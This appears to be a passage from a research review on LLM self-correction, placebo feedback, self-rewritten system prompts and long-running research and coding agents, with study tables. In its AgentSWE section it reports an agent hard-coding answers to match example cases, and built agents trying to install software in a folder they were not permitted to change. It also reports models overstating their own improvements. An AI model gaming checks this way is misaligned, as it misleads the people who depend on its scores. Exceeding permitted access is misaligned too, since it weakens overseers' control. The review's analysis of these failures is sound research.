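A simpler placebo is to send the same message every time. Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, had two models attempt each problem up to 20 times. In one condition, the model wrote feedback on its own answers. In another, it was always told that its answer was correct, and in a third, that its answer was incorrect. The table shows the best score over the 20 rounds, averaged over three runs.

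| Feedback | AIME 2025, GPT-5 mini | AIME 2025, o4-mini | GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 mini | GPQA Diamond, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Always "correct" | 90.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

GPT-5 mini scored almost as well when a placebo replaced its feedback. Its largest drop was one problem out of 30, on the AIME mathematics problems. o4-mini solved about five fewer problems when every message read "correct". Each score is the best of 20 rounds, so the winner's curse inflates them all, though it should affect the differences between scores less.

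Constant verdicts are a poor placebo because they are not neutral. "Incorrect" is false whenever the answer is right, and may push the model to abandon it. "Correct" gives the model a reason to stop looking for mistakes. The losses therefore combine the lack of useful information with the harm from false information. Tu and colleagues suggest that constant criticism is less damaging than constant approval because it makes models recheck their work. That fits o4-mini's results in mathematics but not its results on the GPQA science questions, where constant criticism did more damage. They measured the losses against the models' own feedback, not against attempts without feedback, so the comparison doesn't estimate the difference between placebo feedback and no feedback.

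A placebo with random content avoids constantly pushing the model in one direction. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) used one in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* to test iFlip, a system that edits a text as little as possible to change the label a classifier gives it. For example, iFlip might edit a positive film review until the classifier labels it negative. After a failed edit, the model may receive a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, the classifier's confidence as a number, or a written critique. The placebo is a list of randomly chosen words. The table shows how often OLMo2-7B changed the label.

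| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Logic, editing the premise | Logic, editing the hypothesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 74% | 51% | 78% | 75% |
| Random words | 97% | 79% | 67% | 76% | 80% |
| Influential words (SHAP method) | 97% | 80% | 59% | 76% | 78% |
| Classifier's confidence | 96% | 78% | 66% | 83% | 81% |
| Written critique | 98% | 74% | 64% | 77% | 78% |

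On average, random words did better than the written critique and all four methods of finding influential words, including three not shown here. For the SHAP method, the placebo scored about 5 points higher than the plain condition, and the real feedback scored about 2 points lower than the placebo. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback generally helps and describe the gains from random words as modest, but most of the real signals produced no larger gains. One possible reason is that any list of words prompts the model to edit parts of the text it would otherwise have left alone.

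The experiment used one model, and the table gives no confidence intervals, so the small differences may be noise. The classifier's confidence was the only signal with a higher average than random words, and that lead came entirely from editing hypotheses. Because the confidence is a number, a list of words is also the wrong placebo for it. A fairer test would show the model a false confidence value.

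### Learning from a bare score

A bare score contains so little information that its effect can be hard to detect. In *GREP* (2026), a study of computer-generated room layouts, a model revised five layouts over three rounds. Layouts were scored from 0 to 1. Showing the model its scores raised the result by 0.013 over no feedback (standard error 0.012), while showing it a written report raised it by 0.074 (standard error 0.027). In one room, the model that saw scores never changed the layout, yet the layout's score varied between 0.59 and 0.66. With only five rooms and that much evaluation noise, a modest benefit from the scores could easily go unnoticed. The study also had no placebo report, so part of the written report's advantage may come from its length.

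In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested learning from a bare score on a much larger scale and with a numerical placebo. A model wrote one sentence per turn for 20 turns and received a message such as "Score: 61" after each. It was told to make the score as high or as low as possible. The researchers computed the score from activity inside a language model as it read the sentence, and they designed most of the 42 scoring rules to be hard to guess from the text. They hid the rule in half of the sessions and described it in the other half, usually in technical terms that would be little help in choosing words.

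The placebo sessions differed only in their scores, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 100. The prompt included a warning that the same sentence could get different scores on different turns, which made the random numbers more believable.

By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its results 24 points further in the requested direction with real scores than with random ones, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its results 11 points further. On this scale, 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences. For the other three models, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the difference between real and random scores was within one point of zero.

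This is good evidence that some models can learn from a score alone. Extra attempts and longer prompts can't explain the gain, because the placebo sessions had both. Keeping the luckiest result can't explain it either, because the comparison uses the score on the last turn, not the best so far. Gemma and Qwen could also move scores computed from other models' activity by similar amounts, so they had evidently learned which sentences score well and did not need special access to their own internal workings.

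Learning was very uneven. In one session where Qwen was trying to raise the score, its sentence about the secrets of an ancient library got 78, but its next one, a similar sentence about a mysterious artifact whispering ancient secrets, got 21.

Similar sentences tend to get similar real scores, but random scores can vary widely even between similar sentences, and a model might respond to that variation. If this moves the score in the same direction whether the model is trying to raise or lower it, the effect cancels when the researchers compare the two goals, though Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that it might not always cancel. They considered two placebos that would more closely resemble real scores, replaying the scores from another session and shuffling a session's own scores, but ran neither.

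### A placebo for numerical error

The same three kinds of placebo would work for an agent that fits a curve. Random errors would be unrelated numbers from a similar range. Replayed errors would be the sequence from another run, which would probably fall over time as real errors do. If the errors were shuffled, the script in the opening example might report slope 2's error of 0.022 for slope 1.

Shuffling preserves the most of the real feedback, because the agent still sees the errors its formulas produced, but they are no longer matched to those formulas. The researchers could follow the procedure suggested earlier for a bare function, as long as they chose the final formula by the same rule in both conditions. The agent also must not be able to calculate the error itself, because if it has the data and can run code, it will soon notice that the numbers are wrong.

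None of the curve-fitting or calibration studies described earlier included a placebo condition. The closest tests are the shuffled gene results of Gupta and colleagues and the reassigned training scores of Chan and Mora Jimenez, but neither involved fitting a formula to data.

When an agent receives several errors at once, a placebo can also test whether it uses their pattern. The agent that calibrated the cancer simulator saw a signed error for each of eight age groups. Shuffling those errors among the groups would hide which groups were too high or too low but leave the total squared error unchanged. If the agent calibrated the simulator just as well with the shuffled errors, it would have needed only the overall size of the error.

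## When repeated revision settles and when it keeps changing

A model's accuracy can level off after a few rounds of revision because its answers have stopped changing. It can also level off while the answers are still changing, if each round corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

### Corrected answers and broken answers

Two rates are enough to describe the second case. Suppose that in every round a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and breaks a share d of its right ones. If its accuracy is a, its accuracy in the next round is

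a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c.

Accuracy stops changing when the model breaks as many answers as it corrects, so that ad = (1 − a)c. This happens at the plateau a* = c/(c + d). Rearranging the first formula gives

a′ − a* = (1 − c − d)(a − a*),

so each round multiplies the distance from the plateau by 1 − c − d. If c + d is less than 1, accuracy approaches the plateau from one side. If it is more than 1, accuracy overshoots and then alternates above and below. With c = 0.9 and d = 0.6, for example, it would go from 30% to 75%, 53% and 64% on its way to 60%. A model that switches its answer to a yes-or-no question in every round has c = d = 1, and its accuracy never settles unless it starts at exactly 50%.

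*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to estimate both rates. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered 100 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, then criticised its answers and revised them once.

| First answer | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
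| Right (59) | 47 | 12 |
| Wrong (41) | 27 | 14 |

These counts give d = 12/59 = 0.20, c = 27/41 = 0.66, and a plateau at 76%. In the next table, the figures for revisions 0 and 1 are measured and the rest are predicted.

| Revisions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer is right | 59% | 74% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Some answer so far was right | 59% | 86% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

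Even at the plateau, the model would change 15.5% of all answers from right to wrong in every round and another 15.5% from wrong to right, while accuracy stayed at 76%. Final accuracy does not reflect this turnover, which is a reason to report measures like those in *CyberCorrect* (2026), a system that tracks how often corrections converge, overshoot and oscillate.

A perfect checker would add 22 points after three rounds, which is the gap between the second table's two rows. With only 100 puzzles, the predicted plateau has a standard error of about 5 points.

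Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same two-rate model to derive a rule for when to revise. Accuracy rises only if (1 − a)c is greater than ad, or equivalently if

c/d > a/(1 − a).

For Gemma, c/d is 3.2. Revising helps at 59% accuracy, where a/(1 − a) is 1.4, but would hurt at 90%, where it is 9. With the same c and d, one round would lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 78%. A revision prompt can therefore help on a hard test and hurt on an easy one, even if the model corrects mistakes equally well on both.

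The formula can also give a lower bound on d when nobody has counted the flips. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% when it revised its answers without the answer key. It must have changed nearly half of its right answers to wrong ones, and more than that if it also corrected any wrong answers.

### Whether the rates stay constant

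In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a curve of the same form, in which the distance from the plateau shrinks by a constant factor each round. The two-rate model produces this curve only if every wrong answer is equally easy to fix, whatever happened to it earlier.

That is unlikely, because the wrong answers after Gemma's first revision included 14 it had just failed to fix and 12 it had just broken, and the 14 were probably harder. If the model could never fix those 14, accuracy could not pass 86%, and the predicted 98% in the second row would be impossible. One round of flips isn't enough to measure how much the puzzles differ in how hard they are to fix.

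Another count by Qi and colleagues fits badly with constant rates. If c stayed at 0.66, the language model would correct 88% of its wrong answers within two revisions. But of the 100 puzzles in their count, only four took the model fewer than three steps to answer correctly, while 29 took three, 42 took four and 25 took more. This also conflicts with their one-step figures, in which the model corrected 27 of 41 wrong answers, unless the two analyses count steps differently.

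*Correction and Corruption* (2026) independently defines the same two rates and examines whether they are stable. It tests whether rates measured on some tasks predict results on others, and whether the rates depend on the input and the previous step. For now, the two-rate model is most useful as a warning about flat curves, and its long-run predictions need to be checked against measurements from several rounds.

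### A plateau that better feedback removed

Qi and colleagues also studied a slower loop that changes the model itself. Gemma 3 4B wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. The researchers then trained it to prefer answers it had judged right over those it had judged wrong, and repeated the cycle with the new model.

Accuracy on separate test puzzles rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% over three rounds, with a smaller gain each time. Each of these three results is the best of four settings for how confident the model's judgments had to be. The averages over the four settings were 39.6%, 42.2% and 42.4%. In the third round, three of the four settings scored below the 43.3% model they started from, so that round probably didn't improve the model.

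The model could still improve beyond the plateau. Accuracy rose to 52.6% when correct labels replaced the model's own judgments in the third round. Those judgments were poor at the start. In a test, the untrained model accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones.

### When the feedback is complete and correct

In that loop, bad feedback could explain the stall. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from that of *Feedback Friction*, removed this explanation by using a program that correctly reports every remaining mistake. They tested 19 models on three kinds of writing task, with 480 tasks of each kind. Each run allowed up to eight revisions and stopped at the first success.

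*Exact-length* tasks require a text that has a set number of words and includes three to five given words or phrases. After a failure, the program reports the current count, the target, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrase. *Lexical* tasks require particular words, sometimes in particular positions. *Compositional* tasks set the number of sentences and also forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

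Final success, averaged over the three kinds, ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of exact-length tasks that six of the models had completed after different numbers of revisions.

| Model | First draft | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
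| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The study had no condition without feedback, but the first-draft scores can be used to calculate the most that repeated independent attempts could achieve. If first drafts succeed with average probability p, nine independent drafts would complete at most 1 − (1 − p)⁹ of the tasks, and fewer if some tasks are harder than others. That maximum is 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models completed far more tasks than this, so they must have used the feedback or built on their earlier drafts.

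The same calculation does not show that revision outperformed independent drafts on the lexical tasks. Llama's success rate there rose from 33.3% to 50.8%, but nine independent drafts could in principle have completed up to 97% of the tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 29% of the unfinished exact-length tasks in the first revision, 45% of those still unfinished in the second, 58% in the third and 75% in the fourth. If each revision were an independent try, this rate would stay level or fall, because the easier tasks drop out first. The rising rate means that the unfinished drafts were getting closer to the target, or that the model was learning from its earlier corrections.

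Llama outperformed other small models even when they started from the same drafts, so its advantage did not come from better first drafts. Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models identical drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama completed 84.6% of the tasks and Qwen completed 15.8%. Across six such comparisons, Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points.

### How models respond to a request for seven more words

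The word count lets us compare each requested change with the edit that follows. If a model makes g times the requested change, the remaining error is 1 − g times the old one. Suppose a draft is 40 words too long. With g = 0.5, the excess falls to 20 words and then 10. With g = 1.5, the draft becomes 20 words too short and then 10 too long. With g = 0, the length never changes, and with g above 2, the error grows with each revision.

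Jiang and colleagues measured these responses by keeping a draft fixed and asking models to add or delete between 1 and 50 words. On 48 texts, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the requested direction 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so only 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged in half of its edits. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the median change in length was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. The Qwen3 models did not get steadily closer to the correct response as they got larger.

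Gemma 2 9B completed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, even though its median edit was fairly close to the requested one in both directions. These tasks accept only one word count, so a model can come close on all eight revisions and still miss it every time.

### Drafts that come back

Most failed runs repeated themselves word for word. Jiang and colleagues sorted 12,170 of them by how they ended.

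| Pattern in the failed run | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three drafts identical | 55% | 49% | 71% |
| Ended in a cycle of two to four drafts | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| Some other repeated draft | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| No repeated draft | 15% | 21% | 10% |

In more than half of the failures, the model converged on a faulty text and kept resubmitting it, even though the feedback listed exactly what was wrong. A rule that stops revision when the text stops changing would have counted these runs as finished.

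The twelve models that the researchers ran themselves always chose the most probable next word, which encourages repetition. But this probably doesn't explain the low success rates. In a check on 60 tasks with three of these models, randomly sampling the next word instead changed average success by 5 points or less.

Stalling was also much more common than getting worse, at least among the seven models accessed through an online service. In 90% of their 650 failures to meet an exact word count, the final version was as close to the target as any earlier version. In long research runs, however, the final version often scores lower than an earlier one.

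Among exact-length runs still unfinished after four revisions, repetition strongly predicted failure in the next four. Jiang and colleagues estimated that a run made up entirely of repeats had about one-twentieth the odds of success of a run with none (95% interval for the ratio 0.017 to 0.130), after adjusting for the model, the current error and earlier progress.

When the researchers continued 144 failed runs up to revision 32, only 12 succeeded. Ten of those 12 were among Llama's 24 runs, and three of the other five models had no successes.

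### Better next steps, few finished tasks

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the earlier conversation was causing models to repeat their drafts. They took drafts that two models had repeated and let each model continue with either the full conversation or only the task, the current draft and the feedback on it. The table shows the change, in percentage points, after removing the earlier conversation.

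| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B (83 drafts) | GLM-4 9B (120 drafts) |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft is new | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit goes in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next edit reduces the error | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Task eventually succeeds | +10.8 | +5.0 |

The next step improved a great deal, but most tasks still failed. Final success rose from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. Even Llama's gain is uncertain (exact test, p = 0.064). Judging the change by the next draft alone would have greatly overestimated its value.

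On the other two kinds of task, the effect of removing the conversation depended on the model. Across nine combinations of model and task, the change in the chance of a new draft ranged from −60.6 to +36.0 points. Final success changed by only −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight of them, and the ninth had just 11 drafts.

Some of the negative effects arise when a model's first revision repeats its first draft, because removing the conversation then recreates the prompt that led to the repeat. This happened with 209 drafts, and the model wrote the same text again in 199 cases. Without these cases, the effect for Qwen3 14B on sentence-length tasks went from −31.7 to +13.0 points. Gumaan saw the same repetition after deleting failed commands from the prompt.

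### Text that settles under repeated polishing

The abstracts in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* settled without outside feedback. In each of ten rounds, GPT-5.5 received only the title, the current version, and a request to improve the writing while preserving the content. The study measured each change by *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

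With the usual random sampling, the average edit distance closely followed the curve 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070, where t is the number of earlier rounds. The part above the 0.7% floor therefore shrank by about 60% per round. The close fit (R² = 0.99) is limited evidence for the curve, because it has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only ten averages.

| Setting (50 abstracts each) | Some round left the text unchanged | Last round left it unchanged |
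|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 94% | 56% |
| Most probable word | 100% | 92% |

With random sampling, many abstracts that had stopped changing started again. Even the second setting was not perfectly repeatable. If the same prompt always produced the same output, a text left unchanged in one round would stay unchanged in every later round, but four of the 50 changed in the last round.

The prompt probably contributed to the settling. It instructed GPT-5.5 to keep sentences that were already optimal, avoid needless paraphrasing, and revise only when the change was a genuine improvement. A model that follows these instructions will tend to stop editing once it finds no more problems, whether or not the text is good. The experiment didn't test a prompt without these instructions.

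Unchanging text therefore doesn't show improvement, since a program that returned every abstract untouched would converge immediately. Showing improvement requires comparing the versions, which the study did for ten abstracts with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Gemini chose the final version every time. The average clarity score it gave rose from 4.0 out of 5 for the original to 4.7 after one revision and 5.0 after ten.

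That is some evidence of better writing, but it comes from another language model scoring the same qualities the revision prompt asked for. Gemini also gave every version full marks for technical accuracy, but no human expert checked whether the revised abstracts still described the papers correctly.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also decide when to stop. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt, and most could last up to 20 rounds. In each round, the model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either accepted it or declared that it had finished.

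Stroganov ran each model nine times. In three runs it had no set goal, in three it had to make itself happier, and in three it had to make itself better, by whatever standard it chose.

| Model | Runs it ended itself (of 9) | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% |

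The models that kept revising did so in different ways. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model still did not stop. Its prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, but in a typical round about 30% of the distinct words were new. One accepted revision mostly changed labels, such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded". Gemini went back and forth. In one happiness run it called itself a weaver in rounds 10, 14 and 19 and a gardener or cultivator in rounds 5, 11, 15 and 20, each time criticising the identity it was replacing.

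In Grok-4's self-improvement runs, consecutive prompts soon became almost identical, but the model did not treat the text as finished. In one round, its only edit was to add "health literacy" to a list, and it described this edit as "a genuine step forward".

### A blind test of the accepted changes

Stroganov then checked whether the accepted changes in the self-improvement runs had improved the answers. For each sampled change, he took a question the model had used in its own testing and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, under the old prompt, chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. It judged each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

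| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 42 |

Overall, the new prompt won about as often as the old one, although the model had accepted every change as an improvement. Nine of the 18 wins, all Claude's, came from the first change in a run, where the alternative was no prompt. The other nine came from 60 comparisons of later changes.

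There are too few comparisons for any single model to support strong conclusions. GPT-5.1's new prompts lost 8 to 3, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The Claude models' early stopping looks reasonable, since six comparisons of their later changes came out as two better, two worse and two undecided. However, six comparisons can't rule out a missed improvement.

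In the 20 comparisons for GPT-4o, the judge never picked the same answer in both orders. If it had been choosing at random between equally good answers, it would have done so about half the time, so it was evidently choosing by position. Stroganov takes the result to mean that the prompt kept changing while the answers did not. That may be right, but a judge that strongly prefers one position could also miss a modest difference. The second judge was the same model without a prompt, so it may well have had the same bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

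A single conversation is a noisy measurement, so the models could have caught some of the useless changes by repeating their tests. Stroganov searched all 631 notes in which the models explained or evaluated their changes in the self-improvement runs, and found none in which a model considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. No model repeated a test to find out. Only GPT-5.1 used statistical language, to praise a draft prompt for making its answers more cautious about small samples.

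## Long runs by research and engineering agents

Agents that do research or engineering usually get an outside measurement after each change, such as a trained model's accuracy or a program's running time. A run can last from an hour to several weeks. Measurements take a lot of time or computing power, so most versions get only one, and the loop keeps the version with the best score. That version may not do better than the others on tests the agent never saw.

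### Why the last attempt is rarely the best

*RSIBench-Data* ran four agents on six benchmarks each, for a total of 24 settings. In every round, the agent assembled training data, a fixed service trained the same base model on it, and an evaluation returned a score with records of the model's failures. Each run had a budget of 16 hours and $500 for training. Half of the runs tested four models or fewer, and the longest tested 15.

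A later model outscored the first in 14 of the 24 settings. But in 18 of the 23 settings where the agent continued after its best attempt, the final attempt scored lower than the best one.

No final attempt could have beaten the peak, because the peak is the highest score in the run. Because of the winner's curse, most runs would end below their peak even if quality never changed. If an agent tests five models on 100 tasks each, and all have a true accuracy of 50%, the best of the five scores about 56% on average. A sixth model of the same quality would then seem about 6 points worse on average.

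Chance alone could also produce improvements like these 14. If four models are equally good, the first comes out best only a quarter of the time. Given how many models the agents tested, chance alone would make the first model best in roughly 4 to 8 of the 24 settings, and the last model best in just as many. The first was best in 10 and the last set a new best in only one, partly because ties count in favour of the earlier model. The counts are therefore no evidence that later attempts were generally better, and are weak evidence that some were worse.

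Some individual gains were far too large to be noise. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, none of the first eight models trained by Claude Sonnet 5 scored above 15%. The ninth scored 55.0% and the tenth 55.8%. When the benchmark's organisers evaluated the tenth model again, it scored 49.2%, still well above the base model's 30%.

Across 12 settings, this second evaluation differed from the selection score by an average of 3.9 points. The paper gives both scores for seven settings; the score fell in four and rose in three. The largest change was a fall from 64% to 52% on science questions. Both evaluations used the same tasks, so the second can reveal a lucky score but not overfitting to those tasks.

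In four of the 24 settings, the chosen model scored below the untrained base model. Starting with the base model as the incumbent could have prevented this. The problem is clearer in an extra experiment, in which an agent running Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6. Its scores were 8%, 10%, 21%, 16%, 22% and 21%, so its best-so-far curve rose from 8% to 22% but stayed below the original model's score of 33%.

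The winning version was the one the agent had changed least. The agent had trained it for a single step on one short example, at a negligible learning rate, to check whether training itself was harming the model. This version should score about the same as the original. The 11-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors if the two evaluations are independent. It could be noise, or something other than the training data may have lowered all the scores.

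### Faster programs from uneven revisions

In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs. The agents could use a public test to check a program's output and running time as often as they liked. A private verifier then timed the final version, mostly on unseen, often larger inputs.

Across 16 agents, 472 of the 512 final programs passed the private correctness checks, and 346 of those ran at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. Timing noise can't explain these speedups, because the verifier measured speedups of only 0.92 to 1.02 for the unmodified programs. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, cut running time by an average of 67.4%.

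It is less clear whether successive revisions produced the gains. Liu and colleagues followed 31 earlier runs version by version. In 19 of them, the last correct version was more than 5% faster than the first. Among 70 pairs of consecutive versions, the later version was faster in 36 and set a new record in 26.

Putting the same versions in random order would give similar counts. On average, about 35 of the 70 steps would be faster and up to about 28 would set a record. The last version would be more than 5% faster than the first in at most half of the runs on average, and the chance of this happening in 19 or more of the 31 runs would be up to 14%. These figures are compatible with agents that write versions of varying speed without getting steadily better. The programs could still end up much faster than the originals, because the first correct version may already contain most of the gain.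 The histories came from only seven applications, and most versions were timed only once.

Some changes don't help until another change is in place, which makes uneven progress likely. In a program that simulates quantum circuits, loading certain libraries only when needed made it 1.01 times as fast. After another change let the program avoid those libraries, the same edit made it more than 6 times as fast. An agent that tried the edit first could easily have discarded it.

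Agents that measured speed during their runs succeeded more often, but the measuring may not be the cause. Liu and colleagues examined 480 earlier runs. Agents produced a correct program at least 1.25 times as fast in 11.5% of runs without any timing, 37.1% with timing, and 44.6% with *profiling*, which shows where a program spends its time. After the researchers adjusted for the model and the task, runs with timing saved 4.4 percentage points more running time than runs without it (95% interval −4.0 to 12.8).

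### Early plateaus

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs up to 50 experiments on a problem. One agent proposes experiments, others run them, and their findings go into notes that every agent reads. The system worked on three problems: writing fast code for graphics processors, training a small language model in 20 minutes, and forecasting road traffic.

On all three, the best score so far rose quickly over the first 10 to 15 experiments and had nearly stopped rising by experiment 25 or 30. Independent attempts would produce much the same pattern. If the 50 scores were random draws from one normal distribution, the best so far would on average reach 77% of its final height above the mean by the 15th draw and 91% by the 30th. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the agents had learned most of what there was to learn, or that they had run out of ideas.

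New best scores late in a run can also be too small an improvement to mean anything. Hogan and colleagues scored the small language models in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The three best models designed by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.758, 0.759 and 0.762. Competition for the graphics processors added noise of about 0.05, more than ten times the spread between them. Even so, in its report on the winner, the system attributed that model's lead over the 0.762 model to having ten layers instead of twelve.

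The larger differences are more convincing. In the same system, GPT-5.2's best model scored 0.970, so Opus's lead was about four times the noise. A simpler loop using GPT-5.2 scored 1.020. That loop used *greedy acceptance*, which keeps a change whenever the score improves. On traffic forecasting, 50 rounds of greedy acceptance ended with a slightly larger error (0.0278) than a single attempt (0.0269). Hogan and colleagues attribute this to a poor starting point that the loop could not escape, but each method was run only once, so the difference could also be luck.

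The shared notes carry results from one experiment to the next, so removing them partly tests whether this feedback helps. Without the notes, GPT-5.2's best score worsened from 0.970 to 0.994. But when Hogan and colleagues ran the full system five times, its best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 and averaged 0.994. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the notes helped. Skipping the initial study of the data worsened the best score more, to 1.091, well outside the range of the five full runs.

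The system ranked its experiments by the same validation results that the paper reports, so all of these are selection scores, and the best of 50 is probably somewhat optimistic.

### Near-perfect on the examples, poor on new cases

The largest gap between selection and held-out scores comes from *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which asked coding agents to build other agents. In ten of the tasks, the builder started with an empty folder, a written description of what a customer wanted, and two example cases. It could submit up to ten versions and received a score and comments on each. The final version was then tested on six new cases. Five builders, each based on a different language model, attempted every task once.

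In 11 of these 50 runs, the agent's last score on the examples was at least 90 out of 100, but those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

Overfitting caused some of this. Qwen3.6 built a database agent that searched each request for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for those examples. Its score on the examples rose from 38 to as high as 99 over ten rounds. The last comments noted that some of its output was hard-coded. On five of the six new requests, the agent stopped because it did not recognise the type of request. On the sixth, it looked for a table that did not exist.

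Many other agents failed to run. Of 270 fully recorded attempts at new cases, 139 ended in an error, 15 ran out of time, and 3 failed another basic check, and all of these scored zero. Overfitting evidently caused the database agent's failures, but other agents failed for unrelated reasons, such as trying to install software in a folder they were not allowed to change. The 113 attempts that passed the checks averaged only about 27, so execution failures can't explain all of the low scores.

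A later experiment lets us estimate how much each problem contributed. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rebuild all ten agents, with 1,500 seconds for each case instead of 600. No attempt ran out of time, but 20 of the 60 still produced no valid result.

| What the score covers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Examples, at the last measurement | 70.3 |
| New cases with a valid result | about 47 |
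| All new cases, counting invalid results as zero | 31.5 |

About 16 points of the 39-point drop came from invalid results and about 23 from lower scores on the valid ones. Even the 23 points don't measure overfitting alone, because Wang and colleagues designed the new cases to test requirements that the examples left out, so an agent could score badly just by lacking a feature.

Their five optimisation tasks are a cleaner test because the builder improved a working agent, and the examples and new cases came from the same pool. Over 25 runs, the chosen version gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples but only 1.8 on the new cases, so the examples overstated the gain by 11.3 points. Luck in choosing the version contributed to this, since the builders had only 10 to 50 examples, and in 19 runs the chosen version solved at most one more example than the runner-up. Fitting also contributed,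 since Wang and colleagues found solutions tailored to the examples in 14 runs. In one of these, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the new cases.

The remaining 1.8-point gain has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the average improvement could be zero. All the net gain came from BrowseComp, a test of web research, where the average gain was 16 points. The other four tasks had an average loss of about 1.8 points.

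In one BrowseComp run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash built an agent that raised the held-out score from the original agent's 18 to 46. The first version scored zero on every example, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used this feedback to discover that its requests lacked an authorisation code, which it then restored. The original agent had sent that code all along, so the repair only undid DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own mistake. The gain over the original must have come from other changes, such as a revised research strategy.

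Feedback on examples can still help with new cases. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built two kinds of agent with different numbers of examples, three times each. The table shows average scores on the same four new cases.

| Agent | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF translation | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Making slides from documents | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

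The agents barely worked without examples. It is unclear from this comparison whether the builders needed the scores or only to see what a case looks like. The apparent harm from four examples is also uncertain, because each condition had three runs.

### A benchmark scored only on hidden tests

On 2 December 2026, Scale AI released a benchmark that excludes selection scores from its results. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. The agent starts with a working baseline and has up to 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor. It can check its progress with a validation script as often as it likes during that time, but its final score comes only from a hidden test.

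The score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the score is (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 71%. Results below the baseline get negative scores. Each model attempts every task three times, and the published figure is the average of the three attempts, so the winner's curse does not inflate it.

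| Model | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 29.7% |
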